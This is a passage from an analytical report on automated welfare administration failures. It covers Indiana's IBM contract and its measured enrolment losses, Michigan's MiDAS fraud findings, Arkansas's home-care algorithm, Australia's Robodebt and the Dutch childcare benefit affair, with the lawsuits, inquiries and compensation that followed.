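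As in the invented benefit office, call centre workers who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended refusing an application early so that their processing would look timely. They advised the applicant to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months. Wu and Meyer take this from Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which does not establish how common the practice was. If her account is right, this is a clear case of goal displacement, because a timely refusal had become worth more to the staff than a correct decision.

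The contract may have encouraged this. Its financial penalties for inaccurate processing applied only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened. Some of its other indicators took effect ahead of schedule. If those covered speed, IBM faced a penalty for slowness but none yet for mistakes, much like the worker in the multitask model.

### Comparing the counties

IBM's system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. Then the rollout stopped. The 59 automated counties had 48 per cent of the state's caseload. The other 33, including the one containing Indianapolis, kept the old procedure. Wu and Meyer used this interruption to estimate the system's effect, with records of nearly 3 million recipients linked to tax data.

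They compared the change in the automated counties with the change in the others, a method called *difference-in-differences*, because a recession was driving more people to apply and a simple before-and-after count would have mixed its effect with the system's. Suppose two groups of counties each start with 1,000 recipients. A year later, the recession has raised the number to 1,100 in the counties without the new system, while the automated counties have 935. The automated counties have lost only 65 recipients, but without the system they would presumably have had 1,100 too, so the estimated effect is a fall of 15 per cent (935/1,100 = 0.85).

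The method assumes that both groups of counties would have changed alike without IBM. One reason to doubt this is that the automated counties were poorer, smaller and more rural, but the number of people on food assistance had moved in parallel in the two groups for 18 years. Wu and Meyer excluded the two most populous counties because they resembled none of the automated ones. The results barely changed when they added border counties from neighbouring states or dropped 26 counties that had severe floods in 2008. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, hardly changed.

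| Programme | One year after the launch | Average over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance (SNAP, formerly food stamps) | −15% | −10.1% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Cash aid (TANF, the successor to AFDC) | −24% | −19.0% | No gap |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

The lasting gap in Medicaid is the least certain of these results. IBM introduced the system in whole groups of counties at once, so the counties in a group may have shared other influences too. When Wu and Meyer account for this, the Medicaid estimates are no longer statistically significant, while the short-run estimates for the other two programmes remain significant at the 10 per cent level.

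The figures come from the July 2023 working paper version of *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. The research institute IZA lists the paper as forthcoming in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Wu (2025) dates the current version to October 2024 in his CV, so the final numbers may differ somewhat.

### Who lost their benefits

Most of the difference between the programmes came from renewals. Recipients had to prove again that they qualified every 6 months for cash aid, every 6 to 12 months for food assistance and usually once a year for Medicaid. The rate of new enrolment fell by similar amounts in all three. But the share of recipients who left each month rose by 1.05 percentage points for cash aid, 0.74 for food assistance and a negligible 0.04 for Medicaid.

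Cash aid goes to poorer people, who might have coped worse with any procedure. To test this, Wu and Meyer followed people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5 per cent for cash aid and 4.2 per cent for food assistance, but barely fell for Medicaid. Because the same people had received all three benefits, their poverty or lack of schooling cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is how often recipients had to provide proof for each programme, although Medicaid recipients could also get help from hospitals that wanted their patients insured.

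The people the system lost at application also differed from those it lost at renewal. In the automated counties, people who newly joined food assistance had earlier incomes 8.9 per cent lower than the comparison would predict, so those who failed to get in were comparatively well off. People who left had incomes 7.9 per cent lower and were more often disabled, so the system lost needier people at renewal. Estimates for the other two programmes show a similar pattern but are less precise.

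Wu and Meyer argue that a burdensome procedure deters two groups. Some people do not need the money enough to bother, and they mostly drop out when they first apply. Others need it badly but cannot manage the paperwork, and they are more common among recipients who have to renew. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed this, because the recipients who remained on food assistance were slightly poorer than before, which looks like better targeting.

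Some of the people shut out were probably ineligible. The share of food assistance cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. The system may have reduced fraud, which was one of the contract's aims, but the figures cover the whole state and cannot show whether the automated counties improved more than the others.

### How much of the loss was due to automation

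Wu and Meyer's estimates measure the combined effect of several changes. When a county joined the new system, it lost its caseworkers and got the call centres, the task queue, the demand for scanned documents and IBM's technical faults, all at once. No county experienced only one of these changes, but some of the evidence helps to separate their effects.

Outsourcing is the easiest explanation to set aside. The contract required IBM to help process applications under the old procedures in all 92 counties before introducing the new system region by region. If it did so, IBM was working in both groups of counties, though only one group had the queue. Food assistance in the counties without the new system also kept pace with neighbouring states, which suggests that the contract alone did little harm there. The state might still have run the new system better than IBM did.

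A bad launch probably explains part of the loss. The first 12 counties lost more recipients than counties that joined later. The early counties spent longer under the system, but Wu and Meyer think the later ones may also have known what to prepare for. Enrolment in food assistance began to recover around the time the state and IBM agreed on a plan of corrections in 2009.

The best evidence on caseworkers comes from the replacement system, known as the hybrid. It combined the call centre with the older model of face-to-face contact, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest*. In the following years the enrolment gap closed for cash aid and mostly closed for food assistance, so enrolment could be much higher even with call centres, once people could also see somebody. Caseworkers may also have done work that was not recorded. Enrolment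 in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 per cent in the automated counties, although IBM did not administer it. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers used to tell people about such programmes.

The economy and the programmes' rules also changed in those years, so the recovery is weaker evidence than the original fall. Indiana's experience gives good reason to worry about removing caseworkers while demanding more proof from claimants. It is much weaker evidence about software that decides cases, because state officials still made the final decisions.

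### What IBM had to answer for

In October 2009 Indiana gave notice that it was ending its contract with IBM, citing repeated failures of quality and timeliness. In May 2010 the state and IBM sued each other on the same day, the state for over $170 million and IBM for more than $52 million.

IBM could point to the state's own conduct. The state had expanded the company's work 11 times, and one addition, a health insurance plan, drew far more applications than officials had forecast. State officials had also praised the system. In May 2008 the head of the welfare agency told legislators that it was serving more people than ever, and faster, and that December the governor called it far better than its predecessor. Wu and Meyer estimate that by then the automated counties had substantially fewer recipients than they would have had without automation. The recession may have hidden this shortfall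 from officials who looked only at statewide totals.

The trial judge blamed both sides, describing a "perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", according to Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012). He held that the state had not proved a serious enough breach, and left the state owing IBM $52 million. An appeals court reversed his ruling on the breach in 2014, although The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* reports that one of its judges agreed with him. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court also found that IBM had materially breached the contract.

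The two higher courts applied different tests. The appeals court asked whether IBM had served the policy objectives, which it summarized as expanding access to services in a timely, reliable and efficient way. The Supreme Court looked to the performance standards and indicators, because the contract contained its own test for a serious breach. In the court's view, the parties had already built the objectives into those standards, and under one clause the objectives could not by themselves add to IBM's duties. A company with such a contract is accountable mainly for meeting its indicators. If the indicators had left out wrongful refusals, IBM could have met them while eligible families went unpaid, and the state would have had a much weaker case.

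A new trial judge awarded the state 128 million dollars in damages, including 125 million for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid. The judge then subtracted about 49.5 million that the state owed IBM, mostly for taking over IBM's subcontracts. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, Justice David (2019) upheld the net sum of 78.2 million. Justice Slaughter objected that IBM had never agreed to provide the additional staff and offices that the hybrid required, so the state was charging IBM for the state's own change of plan. In October 2019, almost ten years after the contract ended, the parties were still disputing the date from which interest was owed (Indiana Courts, 2019).

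No family was a party to this case, and the damages went to the state. IBM was answerable to the state under the contract, but the state remained answerable to federal regulators and claimants for what IBM did. When the federal Medicaid agency received complaints in 2009 about wrongful disenrolments and missing notices of the right to appeal, it demanded a correction plan from the state. Claimants also sued the state, and in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state agency's refusal notices explained too little to satisfy the constitutional right to due process.

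### Michigan's automated findings of fraud

Michigan went further than Indiana by automating accusations of fraud. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' reports with employers' records and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. The system created some of these discrepancies itself by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so that someone who had lost a job halfway through appeared to be earning while claiming benefits.

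MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could record intentional fraud without an official reviewing the case. The penalty could reach four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. It reversed about 85 per cent of roughly 40,000 findings that the software had made alone, and about 44 per cent of some 22,000 in which staff were involved. The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial stage of the review. After a reversal, the agency no longer alleged fraud, though some of the claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

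Decisions involving staff were reversed far less often, but this does not show how much the staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. They also worked from the same flags. When the computer has flagged a claim as possible fraud and the claimant has not replied, an official has little evidence to weigh against the flag. Even with staff involved, the error rate was 44 per cent, which is terrible for an accusation of dishonesty.

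Claimants had to sue for a remedy. A federal lawsuit, settled in 2017, pressed the agency to review its findings. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued first that the claimants had sued too late and then that they could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. Later that year, seven years after the suit began, the state agreed to pay $20 million, which, unlike the judgment against IBM, was for the people the system had harmed.

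### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of help elderly and disabled people on a Medicaid programme received at home. Nurses had previously visited them and set the hours using their own judgement. The algorithm used answers from a long assessment to sort people into groups with fixed hours. The department argued that this was fairer, because different nurses had given similar people different amounts of care.

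Some recipients gained hours of home care and others lost them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (Yeung, 2023) describes a person with an amputated foot whom the system classed as having no foot problems, and so as needing less help. Yeung also reports that severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine. She writes that the change harmed half of the state's Medicaid recipients, but the algorithm covered only this home-care programme, so that proportion cannot apply to Medicaid as a whole.

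A recipient could see that her hours had fallen but not why, and the nurse who had filled in the assessment usually could not tell her. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes, took the department to court, and the state had to explain the calculation step by step. This exposed two faults that a single decision letter would not have shown. The software did not properly account for diabetes, and it miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that mostly lowered people's hours.

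In 2018 a state judge struck down the method on a different ground, that the department had not properly informed the public before adopting it. Citron had warned about general rules that people encounter only when the rules are applied to them. The ruling did not settle how many hours anyone should have had, and the same lack of notice would have made even an algorithm without coding faults unlawful.

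### Whether the three agencies drifted

| | Indiana | Michigan | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the purpose? | Correct benefits, paid promptly and with less fraud | Support for the unemployed and recovery of money lost to fraud | Enough care for people to live at home |
| What did the procedure reward? | Timely processing | Penalties collected from claimants | The same hours for the same answers |
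| What did the agency do? | Refused or ended cases over paperwork | Treated mismatches and silence as fraud | Changed many people's hours at once, some of them through coding faults |
| Did the gap widen? | Yes, mostly within a year | Probably at the launch, but there is no earlier error rate | Unknown, since nobody had measured the nurses' accuracy |

Only Indiana has good figures for the last question, and only because the rollout stopped partway. Enrolment in cash aid was 24 per cent lower after one year and 27 per cent lower after two. As in Colorado, a gap that opened so quickly looks more like a failed launch than drift. The early refusals fit the idea of drift better, because they came out of a backlog that grew for more than a year. The governor had openly changed the procedure, but he had not announced that fewer eligible families should get help, and the contract promised these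 families better access. Someone who ranks fraud prevention first can still point to the fall in overpayments and deny that the agency drifted.

From its first day, MiDAS could treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, so the gap between its procedures and its purpose was already wide. These fraud findings continued for almost two years because a known kind of error was not corrected, which does not necessarily mean that the gap was growing.

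Arkansas is the hardest case to judge, because the department's complaint about the nurses may have been justified. If two people with the same needs received 30 and 50 hours, at least one of the nurses was wrong, and a common formula could have brought the programme closer to its purpose. Testing this would have required independent experts to assess how many hours a sample of recipients needed, so that the nurses' and the algorithm's figures could be compared with theirs.

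## 2005 to 2026: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit affair

Michigan's software created false signs of fraud by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Australia did much the same with a whole year's income. In 2015 its federal government began what the public came to call Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an independent inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme arose and why it lasted, and made 57 recommendations. Over many of the same years, the Dutch tax administration demanded ruinous sums from parents who received childcare benefit. Software played a much smaller part there, so comparing the two cases helps to separate the effects of automation from what officials and laws do without it.

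### How a year's income became a fortnightly debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients with casual or part-time jobs report their earnings fortnightly. Employers give the tax office figures that usually cover a longer period. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had long compared the two records, because a higher income in the tax record could mean the state had paid too much. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how compliance officers used to review the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, often asking the recipient and the employer for details.

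Robodebt removed that review. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the new process worked like this:

1. The department took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
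4. If the person failed to do so, it treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment of the benefit.

Kyrou writes that the department also charged a 10 per cent "recovery fee" because it assumed the overpayment was the recipient's fault. In most cases no official took part at any stage.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Ana earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives A$500 each time. She owes nothing. But the department averages her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. On that income she would be entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. The false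 debt totals A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the fee.

Ben and Carla have the same yearly income. They also claim A$500 for 13 fortnights and report no earnings, but both are lying.

| | Income while claiming | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Ben | A$1,000 a fortnight, as in the rest of the year | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Carla | A$2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the rest of the year | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

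Averaging gives the right answer only for Ben, whose income never changed. Many people on benefits have irregular incomes, so the method was least reliable for the group it was most often used on. A compliance officer with a few payslips could have told the three apart.

Ana could still clear herself by finding the payslips. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a notice in 2016 might need six-year-old documents, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. The department had legal powers to get this information from employers but stopped using them. It left the investigating to the person under suspicion, who had less time and no such powers. In 2016 Parliament repealed the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which the Royal Commission wanted restored.

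In late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in a journal for lawyers. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The Royal Commission says, in a passage reposted by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia, that those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments. If so, the scheme was mostly checking files that officers had reasonably left alone. The passage also criticises internal legal advice on the fee. That advice seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaging debt must have failed to report a change in income, which the Royal Commission called "an extraordinary assumption".

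Robodebt used a simple, fixed calculation and coded rules, with no statistical model. The Royal Commission described a very rigid system that could not depart from its defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anyone who could read the rules could have predicted what would happen to Ana, and some of the department's colleagues did predict it.

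### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind them. LSJ traces the essentials of the scheme to a Human Services minute of June 2014, which mentioned no legal barrier. Social Services learned of the proposal in October and asked its own lawyers about it. Late in 2014 the lawyers advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, which required officials to use the income a person had actually received in each fortnight. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

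Human Services had nevertheless put the legal problem in writing by February 2015, when it asked the social services minister, Scott Morrison, for permission to develop the proposal. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the department acknowledged in its request that averaging would need a change in the law and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. It also linked averaging to an online process that would allow 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion, or a little over A$1,150 per check. Officers could not have done that many checks by hand, so the savings depended on automation.

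Morrison gave permission, and on 25 March 2015 the Cabinet committee that approves spending agreed to a version of the proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The government never asked Parliament to change the law, and the scheme began as a pilot later that year.

Colorado's wrong rules came largely from carelessness, but in Australia several officials knew about averaging and knew that it might be unlawful. The ministers on the committee could have asked about averaging only if they had known about it. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point.

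### Rulings that only the loser could read

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier heard social security cases in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Kyrou, the tribunal's president at the time of his speech, reports that between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the legal basis of averaging and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Roughly four in five of these decisions therefore questioned the method's legal basis, although people who appeal are not a random sample of people with debts.

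In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, set aside a debt and held that averaging could not prove an overpayment. He had sent the department questions of law beforehand and invited it to attend. The department did not attend, and it sent a submission that left two of his questions unanswered. It then decided there were no grounds for an appeal, kept using averaging, and in later cases did not tell the tribunal about his decision.

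Human Services neither appealed the tribunal decisions that rejected averaging nor changed its practice. It defended this by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 somebody in the department recommended against appealing a case because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that silence had shielded Social Services from the bad publicity that would have followed if the public had understood the decisions.

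The tribunal could therefore cancel a debt but had no effect on the rule that produced it. The next person with the same problem had to start from the beginning, without being able to read the earlier decision. The Royal Commission found that the head of the department had not been told about the tribunal's rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

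A federal judge later concluded that much of the hardship had been avoidable. In a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, he said that the government could have heeded the tribunal or appealed so that a court could settle the question. The 2015–16 budget, which funded Robodebt, also ended funding for the Administrative Review Council, a body that monitored how federal agencies made decisions. Kyrou thinks the Council would probably have called publicly for the scheme to stop. That is plausible, though the department had already ignored advice it did not like.

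### An Ombudsman who relied on the department

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting on many people with debts they did not recognise. In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to improve it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. In April he concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with law and policy. The scheme then resumed and ran for more than two years.

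The National Anti-Corruption Commission sets out the Royal Commission's findings on how officials from Social Services answered the Ombudsman. At a meeting on 16 January, the officials did not mention the legal advice of 2014. When the Ombudsman's office later asked for legal advice, they sent it a document that combined the 2014 advice with a new and more favourable one. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. The officials also falsely said that Human Services had changed its plans since 2014, so the older advice no longer applied. They withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood.

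This was a failure at the first stage of accountability, the supply of information, and it made the later stages counterproductive. The Ombudsman's finding failed to stop the scheme, and it also let the department answer critics by pointing to an independent investigation. In response, the Royal Commission proposed a legal duty for departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman as well as they can.

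In the preface to its report, the Royal Commission also harshly criticizes the other watchdogs. A summary by the Attorney-General's Department lists the privacy regulator and the office that coordinates government legal services among the checks that did not hinder the scheme. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, released the summary under freedom of information law.

### What Australia repaid and who answered for it

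In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November, after a case reached the Federal Court. In 2020 it reduced the debts to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) gives this sequence.

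Counts of the people involved differ. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports more than 440,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000 victims. The class action covered 648,000 people, some of whom had no debt calculated by income averaging.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$750 million. The Independent correctly describes the A$1.76 billion as debts that the government cancelled or refunded, but TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* wrongly presents it as money the government had recovered.

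The first settlement also included A$112 million in compensation. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024 based on what the Royal Commission had uncovered, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme was supposed to save about A$1 billion, but it has obliged the government to return everything it collected through averaging and to pay A$587 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs.

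Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. In a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an outside judge reopened the matter. A deputy head of the NACC then held 35 days of private hearings.

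In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

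Nobody is likely to be prosecuted as a result. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and criminal courts cannot use key admissions from its hearings. Its finding on the other four covers only whether they had been corrupt as defined by one statute. It was not asked to decide whether they had done their jobs well.

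### A year's benefit for a missing receipt

The Dutch affair began with a different kind of rule, which required parents to be able to prove what they had spent on childcare. Since 2005 working parents in the Netherlands have been able to claim a benefit that covers part of these costs. The tax administration pays it in monthly advances and settles the account after the end of the year, when parents must have their proof ready. There was good reason for this rule, because some childminding agencies had advertised "free" childcare and helped parents claim for costs they never paid.

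Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000, and the parents are supposed to pay the remaining €2,000. At the end of the year, they can prove only €11,500 in payments. If the administration reduced the benefit in proportion, they would keep €9,583 and repay €417. Under the *all-or-nothing* rule, parents who could not prove they had paid all their costs were entitled to no benefit for that year, so the family would have to repay the full €10,000. Gaps in the paperwork, such as a missing signature on a contract, could have the same effect.

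Officials believed the law required this. The act on income-dependent benefits said that a person owed a recovery in full. It did not say that a gap of €500 should reduce a year's entitlement to zero, but officials drew that conclusion from reading it together with the childcare act. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted their interpretation for years, so parents who appealed had little chance. On 23 October 2019, it reversed its position and ruled that the administration could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved and could reduce a disproportionate recovery. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

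The statute's wording did not change between the old rulings and the new one, so it cannot have made the harsh result inevitable, but it did make that result easy to defend. The judges were following a serious reading of a strict text and wanted parents in the same position to receive the same answer. In Australia, the government kept using its method after a low-ranking tribunal repeatedly rejected it, whereas Dutch officials could truthfully say that the highest court agreed with them.

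### Fraud teams and a risk score

In 2013 Dutch media reported that criminals had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands for short stays, registered them there and collected benefits in their names. Members of parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The tax administration set up a team to pursue agencies that helped others commit fraud, and this team also treated the agencies' customers as suspects. In 2014 it stopped the childcare benefit of parents who used one agency, although no one had yet examined their individual files. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these parents. His 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), criticised the administration for leaving them without money or a clear explanation for years.

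Officials could also label a debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence". Parents whose debts were labelled this way could not get a standard repayment plan, so those with the largest debts sometimes had to repay them on the harshest terms. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also describes a requirement that the fight against fraud bring in enough money to cover its own cost. Such a requirement gives officials a reason to prefer a full recovery to a partial one.

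The administration also used a *risk-classification model*, which statistically scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty reports that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they started from a suspicion they could not assess. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration.

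The model recommended whom to check. It did not set entitlements to zero or calculate debts, and the fraud team picked its agencies by other means. Suppose the model flags 1,000 families for officials to check, and each has the same €500 gap in its records. The families lose €10 million in total under the all-or-nothing rule and about €417,000 under the proportional rule. Choosing them by lottery would have spread the harm more fairly across nationalities but would not have reduced the total.

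### Separating the sources of harm

Robodebt did harm by ignoring Australian law, which required officials to use the income a person actually received in each fortnight. Dutch law itself contributed to the harm by putting the burden of proof on parents and requiring repayment in full, so even a conscientious official who followed the usual interpretation could ruin a family.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
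|---|---|---|
| Why debts were too high | Averaging, contrary to the statute | A strict reading of the statute, which the highest court upheld |
| What the software did | Calculated debts and sent demands | Scored applications for checking |
| What officials added | Concealed the legal problem | Suspected whole groups, withheld payment plans |
| Internal legal warning | 2014, before the launch | 2017, after years of recoveries |

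The Dutch entry in the last row refers to Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser in the benefits branch. In a March 2017 memo, she called the treatment of parents at one agency reprehensible and advised compensating them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. She is now the minister of state in charge of repairing the damage.

Software did the most harm in Australia, where it let the department apply an unlawful calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Under the earlier process, an officer who averaged Ana's income might have asked why she claimed benefits only in the second half of the year. But the department also hid legal advice and left the tribunal's rulings unanswered, and it could have done both while averaging by hand. Most of the Dutch affair could have happened without the model. The main exception is the discrimination, because the model systematically applied a suspicion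 about foreigners to a large number of applications.

### Two inquiries and an unfinished repair

A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in November 2020. In its December report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government. The government resigned in January 2021.

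A second and broader inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, reported in February 2024 under the title *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"). It looked further back, at how suspicion of fraud had come to dominate several parts of the benefit system, and warned that it could happen again. Both inquiries found fault with all three branches of the state. That finding is probably accurate, but it also illustrates the problem of many hands. By the time of the second report, the prime minister whose government had resigned had already won the next election.

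Dutch compensation has been generous but slow. About 69,000 people applied, and the state recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. By February 2026 all of these parents had received a full assessment, though about 7,400 had objected to theirs. The average payment was over €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

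By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had applied for compensation for further damage, such as the loss of a job or a house, and 3,300 had received it. The committee that calculated actual losses would have needed another 15 years to deal with the 9,000 parents in its queue, so the government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes that use standard amounts. Parents whose losses don't fit those amounts can ask for an individual calculation afterwards, but it may produce a lower sum.

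One of the faster routes is already behind schedule. The foundation that runs it completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines of the recovery operation and give parents abroad the same support as parents in the Netherlands (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

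Some of the delay may have arisen because the state recognised too many parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, based on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments. They say that the state wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and that senior officials and politicians ignored repeated warnings. If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have qualified, and the minimum payments to them alone came to €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back. On this account, the government went from treating parents as fraudsters because of a missing receipt to being very reluctant to turn anyone away, and parents with the greatest losses had to wait behind people who had lost little or nothing.

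Standard amounts have critics on the other side too. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that they treat two years of trouble much like sixteen. In one such case, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on an opinionated news site, the administration had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother over eight benefit years, partly with good reason. She said she lost her home twice. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to her three children as well, because the state had given too little weight to their interests. The court regarded the family as exceptional, so the ruling does not automatically help other children.

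### Drift, savings or a bad design

Neither country openly changed its purpose, which is one reason to see these cases as drift. Australia still meant to pay people what the law gave them, and the Netherlands still meant to help parents afford childcare. But Dutch practice grew harsher in stages. Officials demanded complete proof, judges upheld this, a scandal about foreign fraudsters led to a special team, and a model directed attention to people without Dutch nationality. Each stage could pass for careful administration. In Australia, averaging had been lawful only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, but it became the normal method. Once the scheme was running, lawyers advised against appeals partly to protect it from exposure. The programme's survival had come to matter more than whether its debts were real, a form of goal displacement Michels would have recognised.

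There is a strong case that political pressure contributed to both affairs. Australian officials promised a billion dollars in savings, which they could not deliver without a method that their colleagues considered unlawful. The Royal Commission was struck by the lengths to which public servants had gone to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". It also heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite what ministers had said. Dutch members of parliament asked for toughness in 2013 and got it. But political pressure explains why someone wanted the scheme better than it explains why nobody stopped it, because governments are normally under pressure to save money and most agencies under such pressure do not mislead an ombudsman.

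Robodebt was also flawed from the outset, as the Royal Commission found. Ana's case shows the averaging error without any data from the rollout, and the department responsible for the law had pointed out the legal problem in 2014. When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement, he was not convinced that the government had known of the flaws from the start. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) quotes him as favouring a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. He had much less evidence than the Royal Commission would have two years later. His view may still be right about many of the people who worked on the scheme, but it no longer fits those who knew about the legal advice and concealed it.

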